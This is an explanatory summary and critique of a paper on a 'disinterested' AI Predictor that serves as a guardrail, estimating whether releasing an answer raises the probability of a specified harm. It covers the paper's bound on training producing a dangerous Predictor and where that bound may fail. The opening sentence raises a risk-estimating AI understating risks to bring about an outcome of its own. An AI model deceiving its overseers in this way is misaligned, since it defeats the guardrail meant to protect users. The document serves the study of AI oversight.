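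A guardrail depends on the system that estimates the risks, and that system might understate them to bring about some outcome of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a certain kind of training makes this unlikely. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data to approximate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign. The data distinguish established facts from things people merely said. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

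The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set amount. Its main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, among Predictors with random initial settings. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

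The proof takes only a few lines, so the conclusion depends on whether R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that causing a major harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if a single misconception, such as treating every gradual change in a user's mood as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, their joint probability could be as high as 1%. For C, they argue that nothing in training favours dangerous Predictors if consequences are never rewarded, though they acknowledge that training could still favour them by accident.

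The theorem also measures danger by the ideal reasoner's probabilities, not the true ones. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the ideal reasoner may consider it unlikely, and a Predictor that matches its estimate will count as safe. The argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, although these are a particular concern for harms that have never happened. It also assumes that many answers that each raise the odds of harm slightly won't together raise them by much.

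Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim about R by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with a similar level of training error. Finding many would refute the claim, but the search could do little to confirm it. The 3/n rule applies here too, so if a random sample of 3,000 Predictors contained no dangerous ones, that would show only that fewer than about one in 1,000 are dangerous. The argument requires them to be far rarer than that.
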